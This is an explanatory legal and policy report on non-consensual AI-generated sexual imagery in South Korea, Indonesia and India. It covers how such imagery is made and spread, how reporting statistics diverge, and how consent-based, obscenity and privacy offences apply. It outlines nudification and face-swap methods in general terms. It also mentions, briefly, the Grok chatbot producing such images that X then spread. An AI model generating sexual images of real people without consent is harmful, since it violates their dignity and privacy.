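# AI-Generated Sexual Imagery Outside Western Jurisdictions: Prosecution, Takedown, Hash Matching, Provenance and Developer Duties

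## What synthetic intimate imagery is and how much of it is reported

Synthetic intimate imagery, commonly called deepfake pornography, is sexual or nude images or video of a real, identifiable person that somebody has made or altered with software without that person's consent. Governments can criminalise and prosecute making or sharing the images, order platforms to take them down, match uploads against known images so that copies do not return, require labels on synthetic media, or put duties on the companies that build the tools. Countries outside the West have made quite different choices. South Korea has a criminal offence based on consent and funds a national centre that gets images deleted. India relies more on the duties of platforms, and Indonesia on an older pornography law and on blocking.

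The vocabulary for this imagery is unsettled. UN Women's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Address Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (2026) defines a deepfake as the use of AI to realistically alter or superimpose a person's features, voice or movements, but notes that the United Nations has no agreed definition. The word covers a politician's faked speech as well as a sexual image, but not crude cut-and-paste images, which may hurt the victim just as much. In the mid-2010s South Koreans spoke of "acquaintance humiliation", a phrase that takes the offender's point of view. Their criminal law has used "false video" since 2020, according to *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a study for a women's policy foundation in Gyeonggi province. Sexual images of invented people fall outside the definition, but *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional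 people* (Jung, 2026) reports that South Korean lawmakers have proposed criminalising those too.

### How people make and spread the images

Face replacement starts with existing sexual footage of someone other than the victim. Software trained on photos of the victim replaces the performer's face with the victim's in each frame, matching the angle, light and expression. The performer, whose body remains in the video, has usually not agreed to this either.

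The other common method begins with an ordinary photo of the victim in clothes. An image model, a program that has learned to generate pictures from a very large number of existing ones, keeps the real face, pose and room but replaces the clothing with an invented naked body. Apps, bots and websites that offer this to the public are called nudification tools, and their users need no skill or existing sexual footage. Anika K (2026) reports in *How Deepfakes Have Become a Safety Threat* that, according to researchers at National Law University Delhi, the training data of many AI models include intimate pictures.

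The cases that reach court often involve simpler technology than this. According to 백 and 박, Han Min-kyung read 124 South Korean first-instance judgments and found more clumsy composites than polished fakes. 백 and 박 also summarise Cho Hye-min's study of 152 judgments. The offender had commissioned the image from someone on social media or Telegram in 22.6% of these, used a phone app in 13.8%, Photoshop in 8.8% and a Telegram bot in 1.3%. The shares add up to less than half, presumably because the method is missing from many judgments. Trials follow the act by months or years, so the figure for bots probably understates current use.

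In the judgments Cho studied, offenders posted the images to Telegram groups in 35.2% of cases and to websites or social media accounts in 28.3%. In 9.4%, they sent the images to the victim or her acquaintances, or threatened to spread them. Human Rights Watch (2024) mentioned one Telegram group with a reported 220,000 members. UN Women describes smaller "humiliation rooms" where members pool a woman's photos with her name, address and family details, and sometimes share lists of possible targets and vote on them. Telegram bots sell the images, offering free trials and rewards for recruiting new users, and link-sharing groups direct people to other rooms, pornography sites and gambling.

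Recommendation systems on open social networks rank posts by the attention they are likely to get, so before any moderator sees a fake, it can reach people who never looked for it. The Delhi researchers cite the images that Grok, the chatbot built into X, produced and X then spread at scale. The material ends up on dedicated websites, which keep it longest. In 2025, 51.6% of the deletion requests made by South Korea's national support centre for victims of digital sex crimes concerned illegal sites, 25.3% search engines and 13.5% social media, according to Asia Economy's *Digital Sex Crimes*. Those shares cover hidden-camera footage and leaked private videos as well as synthetic images.

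Nearly all the victims are young women and girls. In the synthetic-image cases that the support centre took on in 2025, 1,581 victims were female and 35 were male, and 91.2% were in their teens or twenties. The makers tend to be young men, and they often know the victims. All 129 defendants in the judgments Han studied were men. In the judgments Cho studied, 40.3% of offenders had targeted an acquaintance such as a classmate, 6.9% a partner or former partner, and 25.8% a celebrity. Police suspects are even younger than convicted offenders, and about four in five were teenagers in the first ten months of 2024.

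The typical victim differs depending on where researchers look. Security Hero, an American company that surveyed deepfake pornography sites in 2023, found that 94% of the people depicted worked in entertainment, a large share of them Korean singers. Surveys of websites can't cover closed groups of students, where victims don't need to be famous. The balance may also be shifting toward ordinary women and girls. A deletion specialist at the support centre told AFP that her team had seen more and more fakes of them since 2025 (*South Korea’s women web sleuths fight AI deepfake porn*, The Straits Times, 2026).

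### Foreign platforms and existing pornography laws

The victim, the offender and the police are usually in one country, and the company that holds the image is in another. When the support centre traced 26,658 sites, it found 70.8% of them on servers in the United States. South Korean regulators can ask a foreign site to delete an image, but an official told a Seoul forum that "compliance is rare", according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). Regulators can have domestic internet providers block access, but the original stays online for everyone else. In August 2026 the regulator also blocked 64 sites that generate AI pornography, some of it from photos of real people, as Edaily's *실제 인물 사진으로 성적 딥페이크까지…AI 음란물 생성 사이트 64건 차단* (2026) reported. In India and Indonesia, too, the images and tools depend on messaging apps, app stores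 and payment companies that are mostly foreign.

These countries also restrict obscene or pornographic material in general, unlike the United States and most of Europe, where adult pornography is broadly lawful and the objection to a fake has to rest on the missing consent. South Korea's network law forbids distributing obscene images, India's Information Technology Act punishes publishing them electronically, and Indonesia has had a general Pornography Law since 2008. Officials therefore had grounds to remove a sexual deepfake before any deepfake law existed, and without a complaint from the person in it. The drawback is that obscenity offences protect public decency, so they do not consider whether the person depicted consented.

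### What the South Korean counts measure

South Korea publishes an unusual number of figures on this subject, but they are easy to misread because its public bodies count in different units. In a case from Inha University, between November 2022 and August 2024, a group of 15 men used the faces of 17 women students to make about 90 images and videos, which they posted to Telegram about 270 times. A statistician could count this as one case, 15 offenders, 17 victims, 90 items or 270 postings.

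The Standards Commission, which reviews online content and requests its removal or blocking, counts items. It is now called the Broadcasting Media and Communications Standards Commission, though the English-language press often uses its older name, the Korea Communications Standards Commission. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) gives the Commission's totals from 2021. Jung reported that the state-funded Korean Women's Development Institute, which counts crimes, found 31 in 2020 and 550 in 2024. Both figures match the police statistics in 백 and 박, who also give the figures for the years between, the Commission's total for 2020 and the support centre's caseload up to 2024.

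| Year | Items, Standards Commission | Crimes, police | Cases, support centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 473 | 31 | 349 |
| 2021 | 1,913 | 259 | 176 |
| 2022 | 3,574 | 170 | 212 |
| 2023 | 7,187 | 168 | 423 |
| 2024 | 23,109 | 550 | 1,384 |
| 2025 | 15,808 | – | 1,616 |
| 2026, January to August | 17,378 | – | – |

Between 2021 and 2023 the Commission's total nearly quadrupled while recorded crime fell by a third. In 2025 the Commission's total fell by a third while the support centre's caseload grew by 17%. These three figures therefore cannot all measure the same thing.

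The Commission's figures count correction requests, its demands that a platform delete an item or an internet provider block it, although the Korea Herald describes them as cases received for review. The Commission used the label "correction requests" when it gave the numbers to parliament, according to Asia Economy's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Up Twelvefold... Monitoring Staff Remain Stagnant*. The total therefore depends on how hard the Commission looks. In 2021 a single sweep for fakes of K-pop singers produced 614 requests, according to Cha's *K-Pop Idol Deepfake Damage... Broadcasting Review Committee Urges Agencies to Actively Report*. That was almost a third of the year's total. On 28 August 2024, amid public anger over fakes of schoolgirls and students, the Commission announced closer monitoring. Its requests rose from 1,519 in August to an average of 3,789 a month for the rest of the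 year, according to Asia Economy's *Comprehensive Measures Against Deepfake Sexual Crime Videos Lead to 2.5x Increase*. Those four months supplied about two thirds of the 2024 total. More fakes may well have been circulating that autumn, but the effect of any such increase cannot be distinguished from that of closer monitoring using these figures.

The fall in 2025 is mostly an artefact. The Commission reported 15,808 correction requests for January to August 2025, and the same figure is now used for the whole year, most likely because it issued none after August. Its subcommittee for digital sex crimes ran only until September, when a new Commission replaced the old one, and cases piled up until a new subcommittee began work in spring 2026. The new subcommittee cleared the backlog in five weeks, and DigitalToday reported that 10,567 of its correction requests were for deepfake videos. The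 2026 total probably includes these requests, in which case well over half of it comes from the backlog. The new subcommittee also had foreign operators voluntarily remove another 47,165 items before any review, which would not be counted as correction requests.

The police series has a different weakness in its first year. The offence of making or distributing false sexual images came into force only in June 2020, so the 31 crimes recorded that year cover about six months of a law that few victims or officers knew. The increase to 2024 is roughly twofold when measured from 2021, but more than seventeenfold between the Institute's endpoints. In the last months of 2024, the police were also running a special crackdown and parliament had just widened the offence, both of which would raise recorded crime even if the number of images had not changed.

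Even the 550 is hard to reconcile with other police figures, since officers had received 964 reports by late October 2024. Part of the gap may come from classification, because police can file cases with underage victims under the law on child sexual exploitation material, which is counted separately. Other victims never went to the police. 백 and 박 write that before 2024 many gave up on reporting because they assumed no one would catch the offender, and a woman who does not know the images exist cannot report them.

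Measuring prevalence, the share of people this has happened to, requires a population survey. In November 2024, South Korea's education ministry surveyed 2,145 pupils in the first two years of middle and high school. Of these, 2.8% said someone had used their image in a sexual deepfake at least once, and 4.7% had seen such material. South Korea has well over a million pupils in those grades, so 2.8% would mean more than 28,000 victims among them. That estimate is shaky because it rests on about 60 pupils, who answered at the height of a national alarm, and it misses victims who have not found out. But it is about fifty times the number of such crimes that police recorded for the whole population that year, and the survey error would have to be enormous to close that gap.

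Sound figures for India and Indonesia are hard to find. Law School Policy Review (2026) listed all nine Indian judgments to date on requests to remove sexually explicit deepfakes from websites. At least two of the claimants were men, including the film actor Anil Kapoor, who relied partly on personality rights, the claim to control the use of one's own name and likeness. Men are about 2% of victims in the South Korean caseload, so the Indian list reflects who can afford to go to the Delhi High Court. Security Hero classed 2% of the people in its 2023 survey as Indian and 53% as South Korean, and did not name Indonesia. The survey covered public websites and mostly found entertainers, so those shares reflect the worldwide fame of Korean pop and give no reason to think that an Indonesian student is safer than a Korean one.

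### A typical case

*어느 날 내가 딥페이크 피해자가 됐다* (김 and 안, November 2026) describes a woman whose friend messaged to ask whether she was the person in some strange pictures on Telegram. Someone had made sexual composites from photos on her social media account. Suppose something similar happens at a university. An adult student learns that a fellow student ran twelve of her public photos through a nudification tool, kept the results and posted three of them to a Telegram group. She had chosen to make the original photos public but had not agreed to any other use of them.

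If she tells no one, none of the South Korean totals changes. If she goes to the police, they may record one crime, and the support centre would open one case. The Commission would count up to three items, or more if members of the group had reposted them and its nine reviewers found the copies. The Commission would not count the nine images that the fellow student kept back.

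## Writing an offence based on consent

A consent-based offence depends on whether the depicted person agreed, however mild or explicit the picture is. Legislators must still decide whether making an image is a crime before anyone else sees it, whether keeping or viewing one is a crime, whether the image must show a real person, and how heavy the penalties should be. South Korea has taken a position on all of these questions since 2020 and revised much of it in 2024. The offence is in Article 14-2 of the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes (the sexual crimes act).

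Before 2020, South Korean prosecutors had to use offences written for other conduct. In April 2017 a man sent the photo, name, age and address of a 20-year-old woman he knew to an unknown person who made composite images, asked for a fake nude and got one. Prosecutors charged him with instigating the production of an obscene picture, among other things. In December 2023 the Supreme Court (대법원, 2023) quashed his convictions and sent the case to the Seoul High Court. Prosecutors could not use Article 14-2, which dates from 2020, because Article 1 of the Criminal Act applies the law in force at the time of the act.

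Under the article, anyone who edits, combines or processes a photo, video or audio recording of a person's face, body or voice, against that person's will, into a form that could arouse sexual desire or shame commits an offence. The article is not limited to any technology, so it covers a clumsy Photoshop collage as well as a convincing face replacement, which suits the cases that reach South Korean courts. Each act also requires separate consent. A woman who let her boyfriend make a sexual composite of her has not agreed to his posting it, and paragraph 2 makes the posting a separate crime.

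The words about desire or shame fit a little awkwardly with a consent-based offence because they concern the effect the image might have, which is closer to obscenity law. Han Min-kyung, whose reading of 124 judgments 백 and 박 summarise, would base the offence on a "sexual personality right", a person's right not to become a sexual object against her will. In 2026 the Justice Ministry formed a working group with the gender equality ministry and victims' organisations, and its agenda includes a change to the act's terminology.

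### Making an image without sharing it

The 2020 version punished making an image only if the maker meant to distribute it. Distribution was a separate crime. Both carried a maximum of five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, about $36,000 at the 2026 exchange rate.

The student described earlier ran twelve of a classmate's photos through a nudification tool and posted three of the results to Telegram. Under the 2020 text, the three posted images were straightforward to prosecute. For the nine he kept, prosecutors had to prove that he already meant to share them when he made them. The three posts would have helped. Against someone who had posted nothing, prosecutors would have needed messages or other evidence of a plan, since he could say he had made the images for himself. Han found that intent decided guilt in the judgments she read, and that courts interpreted the requirement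 strictly.

There is a serious case for such a requirement. An image that nobody but its maker has seen has not damaged anyone's reputation, and a state that punishes it comes close to punishing a private fantasy. The police can also find such an image only by searching someone's device, usually for another reason.

The case against starts with Article 14 of the same act, which punishes secretly filming a person's body whether or not the person filming plans to show anyone. BizHanKook's *Flash in the pan when incidents hit, copy-paste content* called the different treatment of composites a dangerous loophole, since they also carried lighter sentences. The comparison isn't perfect, because a hidden camera intrudes on something that really happened and a composite does not. But in both cases the offender alone decides whether the picture gets out, and the person in it often doesn't know it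 exists.

Fear of distribution is a large part of what victims report. In 2024 the national support centre recorded 4,358 cases of what it calls distribution anxiety, more than of any other kind of harm and about a quarter of its caseload. That figure covers all intimate footage, real and fake. 백 and 박 add that victims also worry about whether an image exists and who might have it, and that some abusers exploit this by threatening people with footage they do not have. An offence that requires distribution, or proof that somebody planned it, does not help a woman who finds fakes of herself on a colleague's laptop.

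Parliament dropped the requirement within weeks of the first reports about fakes of schoolgirls and students. CBS News' *South Korea set to criminalize possessing or watching sexually explicit deepfake videos* (2024) quoted the journalist Ko Narin, whose investigation for the Hankyoreh newspaper had helped to start the scandal, on a group of more than 2,000 members for pupils at a single school. Protesters in Seoul accused the state of being an accomplice. The National Assembly passed the amendment on 26 September 2024, and since it became law on 16 October, making the image against the person's will has been enough to commit the offence.

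All twelve images in the example would now be offences if he made them after that date. The law at the time of the act applies, so someone who made a fake in August 2024 without intending to share it did not commit this crime, although keeping it after 16 October would presumably fall under the new possession offence.

England and Wales have also dropped any requirement about motive. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a survey for the Northern Ireland Assembly, describes their 2025 offence of intentionally creating or requesting an intimate image without the person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consented. The reference to belief settles how the law treats someone who honestly but wrongly thought he had permission, which Article 14-2 leaves to the courts. In the Republic of Ireland, by contrast, the sharing offence that carries up to seven years in prison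 requires that the sharer intended harm or was reckless about it. A defendant can therefore argue that he meant it as a joke. That argument would matter a good deal in South Korea, where 54.8% of pupils in the education ministry's 2024 survey gave "as a prank" as a reason why people make these images.

### Keeping an image and looking at it

Until October 2024, it was not a crime in South Korea to watch or save sexual deepfakes. Jo and Jang's *Ex-Girlfriend and Unspecified Women's Sexual Exploitation 'Deepfake' Viewers Cannot Be Punished* describes a man who put his former girlfriend's face on another person's body, spread the videos on Instagram and messaged her repeatedly. Police arrested him, but his viewers had committed no offence. The new paragraph 4 makes it a crime to possess, buy, store or view such an image, with a maximum penalty of three years in prison or a fine of 30 million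 won.

The argument for this is partly about demand. A Telegram group with thousands of members may contain only a handful who make images, while the others supply attention, requests and sometimes money. Members who save an image can also post it again after a platform deletes the original, and an offence that covers only makers and distributors leaves those saved copies legal to keep. There was also a precedent, since the act already punished possessing or viewing illegally filmed footage.

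The main objection in parliament was that people might commit the crime without realising it. Messaging apps can save images automatically, and a convincing fake may look like ordinary pornography to someone who does not know the woman in it. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee therefore inserted "knowingly" into paragraph 4 on 25 September 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished* (2024) reported the debate that preceded the change, and The Korea Times' *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing imprisonment* described the change as a clarification to protect those who stored or viewed the material unknowingly.

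The word lasted one day. Opponents thought it would clash with the existing legal system and its terminology, and the opposition party moved an amendment to delete it before the final vote. The assembly approved the deletion and then passed the bill by 241 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment* concluded that people can now be punished even if they did not know a video was a deepfake.

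This conclusion is probably too strong. Article 13 of the Criminal Act exempts anyone who did not recognise the facts that make up an offence, unless a statute provides otherwise, and nothing in paragraph 4 does. The parallel offence of possessing illegally filmed footage does not contain the word "knowingly" either. If the word had appeared in only one of the two offences, a defence lawyer could have argued that it required something extra, such as certainty that the image was fake. That would explain the objection about terminology. The deletion removed an express promise to the public, and perhaps an additional argument for defendants, but prosecutors should still have to show that the person understood what he was looking at.

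The breadth of the paragraph is a better reason for concern. It contains no exception for a victim who saves the images as evidence, a journalist who examines them or a friend who opens a link to check whether it shows someone she knows. No sensible prosecutor would charge them, but the text leaves that to the prosecutor's judgment. Choi Jin-eung, whom 백 and 박 also summarise, recommended in 2024 that any deepfake offence should state its exemptions. Viewing is also harder to prove than possession. A saved file stays on the phone, but someone who watched a video in a chat group and closed it may leave only evidence that he belonged to the group, which does not show that he looked at any particular image.

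The paragraph has also created an oddity in South Korean law. A man commits a crime by keeping a fake of his former girlfriend made without her consent, but not by keeping a real sex video that she agreed to at the time, even if she has since asked him to delete it. Support workers see many leaks of recordings kept after a relationship ends, and 백 and 박 want a new offence of keeping one against the person's will. Since the law already treats consent to making and consent to sharing separately, it is hard to see why it shouldn't also require consent to keeping.

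### Whether the image must show a real person

Article 14-2 presupposes that the maker acted against someone's will, so prosecutors have to show that this person exists. In 2025 the Dong-A Ilbo newspaper reported on a man tried at the district court in Goyang, near Seoul, for distributing sexual deepfakes. Prosecutors alleged that he had shared AI-generated pictures of nude women in a Telegram chat room, and his lawyer argued that the women were virtual. Jung recounts that the court acquitted him because the evidence did not establish whether any real victims existed.

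The court found only that nobody had proved the women were real, not that they were invented, and this difficulty may recur. A victim who reports a fake of herself can show that it depicts a real person. But if police find a chat room before any victim comes forward, they have faces but no names, and a face invented by a model can look exactly like a real stranger's.

Representative Huh Young and nine other lawmakers of the ruling Democratic Party have proposed closing the gap by dropping the requirement that the material depict a real person. Their bill covers anyone who uses AI or similar technology to make sexually explicit material of a fictional person, or of any representation that people could mistake for a real individual. Making or distributing it would carry up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won, and possessing, buying, storing or watching it up to three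 years or 30 million won. The penalties for fakes of real people are the same. As of 11 August 2026, the bill was before a subcommittee of the National Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee for detailed review.

The sponsors argue that virtual people have become hard to tell from real ones and that the resulting material causes sexual humiliation or disgust. A stronger, practical argument is that the bill would remove the defence that the woman doesn't exist, which is easy to raise and hard to rebut if the police cannot trace her. Some would add that no generated body is wholly invented, since researchers in Delhi have found intimate pictures of real people in the training data of many models.

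Consent cannot be the basis of an offence when the person depicted does not exist. The remaining objection is to the material itself, and South Korea's obscenity law already covers that with much lighter penalties. The network law punishes distributing or publicly displaying obscene images online with up to one year in prison or a fine of 10 million won, whoever appears in them. The gap that the sponsors describe is therefore narrower than it sounds, at least for people who share such pictures. The bill would raise the maximum prison term for them sevenfold. It would also reach private conduct that the network law does not cover. Someone could face three years in prison for possessing a realistic picture of an invented person, although possessing ordinary pornography with real performers is no offence.

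The test of whether people could mistake the figure for a real individual excludes obvious cartoons, but police and courts would still have to judge film effects, digital art and half-realistic game characters. Jeong Gyeong-hwan, in a 2025 article that 백 and 박 summarise, already found Article 14-2 too loosely defined, and a bill that required no real victim would make that problem worse. Jeong wanted the law to define what counts as a composite, whether the victim must be identifiable and what intent each participant must have, so that it does not restrict legitimate expression.

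South Korean law does not require a real victim when sexual material depicts children. In an August 2025 judgment, the Supreme Court (대법원, 2025) explained that the definition of child sexual exploitation material extends to people or representations that viewers can clearly recognise as minors. Supporters of the Huh bill could cite this as a precedent, but it rests on the protection of children as a group, and adults as a group do not need to be protected from the idea of sex. The wider definition has not made every prosecution easy. According to Herald Business, a court in Cheonan acquitted a man in his twenties of possessing child sexual exploitation material, although he had paid 20,000 won, about $13, for pictures that put the faces of underage celebrities on other women's nude bodies.

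The debate about invented people has drawn attention away from a gap in Article 14-2 that affects real ones. The article defines the crime as altering an existing recording of the victim. 백 and 박 point out that a model may be able to produce a sexual image of a specific woman without any original photo being edited, and they expect offenders to use this to evade the law, though the harm to her would be the same. The gap also covers cases without AI, such as when someone posts a woman's ordinary photos and personal details next to a sex video of somebody else so that readers assume it is her. 백 and 박 write that the article does not apply there because nobody has altered anything. Yang (2024), in *Amendments to Digital Sex Crime Laws in South Korea*, notes continuing criticism of how the country's digital sex crime provisions define the punishable conduct, after a decade of amendments to widen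 them.

The wording of New South Wales's new offence would solve the problem of the missing photo. The offence covers creating intimate material of a simulated person without the consent of the real person the material is meant to represent, so it requires a real victim but no original recording. It would not have changed the result in Goyang, where no such person was known, but that is arguably the right result for an offence justified entirely by the lack of someone's consent.

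### How heavy the penalties are

The 2024 amendment raised the maximum prison term for making or distributing an image from five to seven years and left the maximum fine at 50 million won. The committee chose seven years to match the maximum for illegal filming. Distributing images online for profit previously carried a maximum of seven years and now carries a minimum of three. Sentences for habitual offenders can be increased by up to half.

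Parliament also extended the offence of blackmailing someone with intimate images, which had covered only filmed material, to include composites. The minimum sentence is one year in prison, or three years if the threat makes the victim act against her will. Since June 2025, courts have also been able to confiscate the proceeds.

The table compares these choices with a few Western ones from Bailie's survey, which covers adult victims, and with the pending bill.

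| Law | Is making an image enough? | Possession and viewing | Who must appear | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2020 to October 2024 | Only with intent to distribute | Not crimes | A real person | 5 years; 7 for profit |
| South Korea, since October 2024 | Yes | Both crimes | A real person | 7 years, with a 3-year minimum for profit; 3 for possession or viewing |
| South Korea, Huh bill (pending) | Yes | Both crimes | A fictional person who could pass for real | 7 years; 3 for possession or viewing |
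| Netherlands | Yes | Possession is a crime | A real person | 1 year; 2 for distribution |
| Florida | Yes | Possession is a crime if the holder intends to promote the image maliciously | An identifiable person | 5 years |
| United States, federal | No, only publishing or threatening to publish | Not covered | An identifiable person | 2 years |

Few of the laws in the survey reach as far as South Korea's. It sets the same maximum sentence for making an image and keeping it private as for posting it. Victoria, South Australia and Texas do the same, whereas Dutch law allows twice as long a sentence for distribution. Canada's maximum is higher than South Korea's, at ten years, but it applies to distribution. South Korean judges can still punish posting more severely than private possession by the maker, but the statute gives them no guidance on how much more severely.

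It is doubtful that a maximum sentence of seven years deters more than one of five. When the education ministry asked pupils why such incidents happen, 38.2% chose weak punishment for those who are caught, which supports the increase. But 44.1% thought that offenders did not expect to be caught, and a longer sentence does not change that expectation. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials* reports that Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, introducing the amendment to his cabinet in October 2024, said many offenders were teenagers who did not realise that this was a serious crime. A high maximum may help to make that clear, but it cannot be applied to the youngest suspects. Of the 506 people police caught for sexual deepfakes in the first ten months of 2024, 78 were under 14, too young for any criminal penalty.

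## Prosecuting under obscenity and decency law

Prosecutors in a country without an offence like South Korea's Article 14-2 have to charge sexual deepfakes under a statute written for something else. Voyeurism and privacy offences usually cover only camera recordings of a real body, so they exclude generated images, however badly those images hurt the people they resemble. Obscenity and decency offences cover indecent material of any origin, including generated images, but many apply only once somebody publishes or sends the material. Indonesia's law, which changed at the start of 2026, reaches further.

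### Indonesia's pornography offences

Indonesia's Pornography Law of 2008 defines pornography to include sketches, illustrations, animations and cartoons as well as photographs, so nobody has to have posed for the picture. The material must also contain obscenity or sexual exploitation that violates society's norms of decency. An earlier draft, translated in Indonesia Matters' *Porn Laws in English* (2008), referred to "sexual material that is made by humans". That wording would have let a defence lawyer argue today that an AI model had made the picture, but Parliament dropped it before passing the law. Article 172 of the new Criminal Code, in force since 2 January 2026, repeats the enacted definition almost word for word.

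Prosecutors often preferred the Electronic Information and Transactions Law (ITE Law). *Kajian Akademik Pemantauan Pelaksanaan Undang Undang Nomor 44 Tahun 2008 tentang Pornografi* (2023), a review by the expert staff of Indonesia's parliament (DPR RI), found that the authorities applied the Pornography Law inconsistently because they favoured other statutes that overlap with it. The 2024 version of Article 27(1) of the ITE Law forbade intentionally spreading electronic content that violates decency, without the right to do so, to make it known to the public. The maximum sentence was six years.

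In *Pertanggungjawaban Pidana terhadap Pelaku Penyebaran Foto Asusila di Media Sosial*, Tinambunan, Rahmiati and Latukau (2026) analyse a case of this sort that involved real pictures. A man had photos that a woman had sent him privately, and screenshots from a video call. After a quarrel he posted them on Facebook and sent them to others through Messenger and WhatsApp to shame her. Prosecutors charged him under the Pornography Law or, in the alternative, the ITE Law. In 2025 the district court in Tanjung Pandan convicted him under the ITE Law and sentenced him to two years and three months. He was already in prison for assaulting the same woman.

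Most of that reasoning would apply to a fake, since the court had to find only that the pictures were indecent and that he had spread them deliberately and without right. Tinambunan and colleagues explain that he had no right to spread them because the woman had not agreed. Consent therefore mattered to this decency offence, but only through the words "without right". The judgment did not order restitution or deletion of the photos.

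Such a charge now falls under Article 407 of the new code, which originally set a prison term of six months to ten years for pornography. Indonesia amended the code on the day it took effect. The amending law keeps the ten-year maximum but drops the six-month minimum, because its drafters wanted to reserve minimum sentences for special categories of crime (Republik Indonesia, 2026). A judge can also impose a fine of up to 2 billion rupiah, a little over $100,000, instead of prison. The amendment did not change Article 172.

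The code also repealed Article 27(1) of the ITE Law and Article 29 of the Pornography Law, that law's main penalty clause, and replaced references to them with references to Article 407. This helps prosecutors in deepfake cases because Article 407 lists producing and making pornography as well as copying, spreading, offering, selling and providing it. Waldyan and Hasibuan's *Kriminalisasi Penyalahgunaaan Deepfake AI untuk Konten Pornografi* describes a legal vacuum, since the ITE Law's decency offence dealt with distribution and the Sexual Violence Crimes Law does not mention AI manipulation. The paper is right that no Indonesian statute names deepfakes, but it compares only those two laws, and "vacuum" is too strong when making a generated sexual picture can fall under a ten-year offence.

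Article 407 also drops the phrases "without right" and "for the public to know" from the offences it merged. As a result, the offence no longer depends on whether the person in the picture agreed, and a single private message might count as providing pornography. The code exempts works of art, culture, sport, health and science. The ITE Law had another exemption, in Article 45(2), for people who spread indecent content in the public interest or to defend themselves. That paragraph is not on the list of repeals, so it arguably now applies to Article 407, but courts will have to confirm this. If it does apply, it could protect a victim who shows a fake to a journalist.

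Article 3 of the code applies the new law to conduct before 2026 unless the old law is more favourable to the defendant. Someone who posted a fake in December 2025 can therefore argue for the six-year maximum in Article 27(1). Prosecutors could answer that the old Pornography Law already allowed twelve years.

The most important limit on the making offence is an exemption for private use. The official explanation of Article 4 of the Pornography Law excludes making pornography for oneself and one's own interest. Article 4 survived the repeal, and a judge applying Article 407 has good reason to read "making" the same way. Keeping pornography remains a separate offence under Articles 6 and 32 of the Pornography Law, with a maximum sentence of four years, but the explanation of Article 6 also exempts personal use. A man who generates fakes of a classmate and shows nobody can rely on both exemptions.

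### Whether "recording" covers a generated image

Article 14 of Indonesia's 2022 Sexual Violence Crimes Law is the closest to South Korea's offence because it depends on consent. It punishes anyone who, without right, makes a recording or takes a picture or screenshot with sexual content against the will, or without the consent, of the person who is its object. The maximum sentence is four years, or six if the offender uses the material to threaten, coerce or deceive.

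A face-swapped video or a nudified photo is hard to bring under those words, because software computed the naked body and no one recorded it. A generous judge might rely on the phrase "takes a picture". The Indonesian word *gambar* means any image, so a man who saves the program's output has, in a sense, taken a sexual image of the woman. In ordinary Indonesian, however, the phrase means photographing. The picture he took from her social media account was not sexual, and the sexual picture did not exist until the program made it. Article 1 of the new code forbids courts from establishing an offence by analogy, so the generous reading is risky for a prosecutor. The words apply more easily to a member of a Telegram group who takes a screenshot of the fake than to the person who made it.

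Sharing the fake is also hard to prosecute. Article 14 punishes sending sexual content against the recipient's will, so it would cover a man who sends the fake to the victim but not one who posts it to a group whose members are happy to receive it, although posting it usually does her more harm. The police also need a complaint from the victim unless she is a child or has a disability.

Prosecutors have two other options that do not require the image to have come from a camera. Article 5 of the same law punishes non-physical sexual acts that aim to degrade someone, but only with up to nine months in prison. Article 35 of the ITE Law, which the new code did not repeal, allows up to twelve years for creating or altering electronic information so that others will treat it as authentic. It could cover the manipulation itself, which Waldyan and Hasibuan find missing from Indonesian law, but only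 if the maker wanted people to believe the picture was real. Someone who posts an image in a channel openly devoted to fakes has a good defense to that charge.

Police are already dealing with these cases. *Penegakan Hukum terhadap Tindak Pidana Penyebaran Konten Asusila dengan Teknik Deepfake* (Nugraha and Indawati, 2026), a case study of the city police in Malang, East Java, describes a shift from conventional pornography to images that offenders manipulate with AI.

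### India

The Indian provisions that depend on consent fit generated images even less well. Section 66E of the Information Technology Act punishes anyone who captures, publishes or transmits "the image of a private area of any person" without that person's consent, in circumstances that violate their privacy. The maximum sentence is three years. The act defines "capture" as videotaping, photographing, filming or recording by any means. The circumstances are those in which a person could reasonably expect to undress without being recorded, or expect the public not to see their private area. The private area shown in a nudified photo is not a real person's. A face-swapped video shows the performer's body, and the woman whose face was added did not undress for it.

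The voyeurism offence in section 77 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code that replaced the Indian Penal Code in July 2024, also presupposes that a private act took place. It applies to anyone who watches a woman engaging in a private act, captures an image of her doing so, or disseminates that image, so it protects only women. A first conviction carries one to three years in prison. Under an explanation to the section, a woman who agreed to the filming has not thereby agreed to its dissemination, a distinction that deepfake victims need.

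The remaining option is obscenity law. Section 67 of India's Information Technology Act punishes anyone who publishes or transmits electronic material that is lascivious, appeals to prurient interest or tends to deprave and corrupt its likely audience, with up to three years in prison for a first offence. Section 67A raises this to five years for material that contains a "sexually explicit act or conduct". Neither section requires a photograph or a real person, and "transmits" covers a message to a single friend. But both require publication or transmission, so they do not cover someone who makes a fake and keeps it.

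Whether section 67 or 67A applies, if either does, depends on what the image shows. A face-swapped sex video clearly falls under section 67A. A nudified photo of a woman standing in her garden shows no sexual act, so a prosecutor may have only section 67. Even section 67 may not apply, because India's Supreme Court held in *Aveek Sarkar v. State of West Bengal* (2014) that a picture of a naked or half-naked woman is not obscene in itself. That case concerned a magazine photograph of a couple who had posed willingly, but the same rule could help a defendant who made a mild deepfake without the victim's consent.

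The general obscenity offence in the criminal code, section 294, might fill the gap for images that nobody has yet shared. It covers making or possessing obscene objects for sale, distribution or circulation, a purpose requirement much like South Korea's pre-2024 requirement of intent to distribute. In *Sharat Babu Digumarti v. Government of NCT of Delhi* (2016), however, the Supreme Court held that the Information Technology Act displaced the equivalent section of the old penal code in cases of electronic obscenity. The new section expressly mentions electronic content, so prosecutors may argue that the ruling no longer applies.

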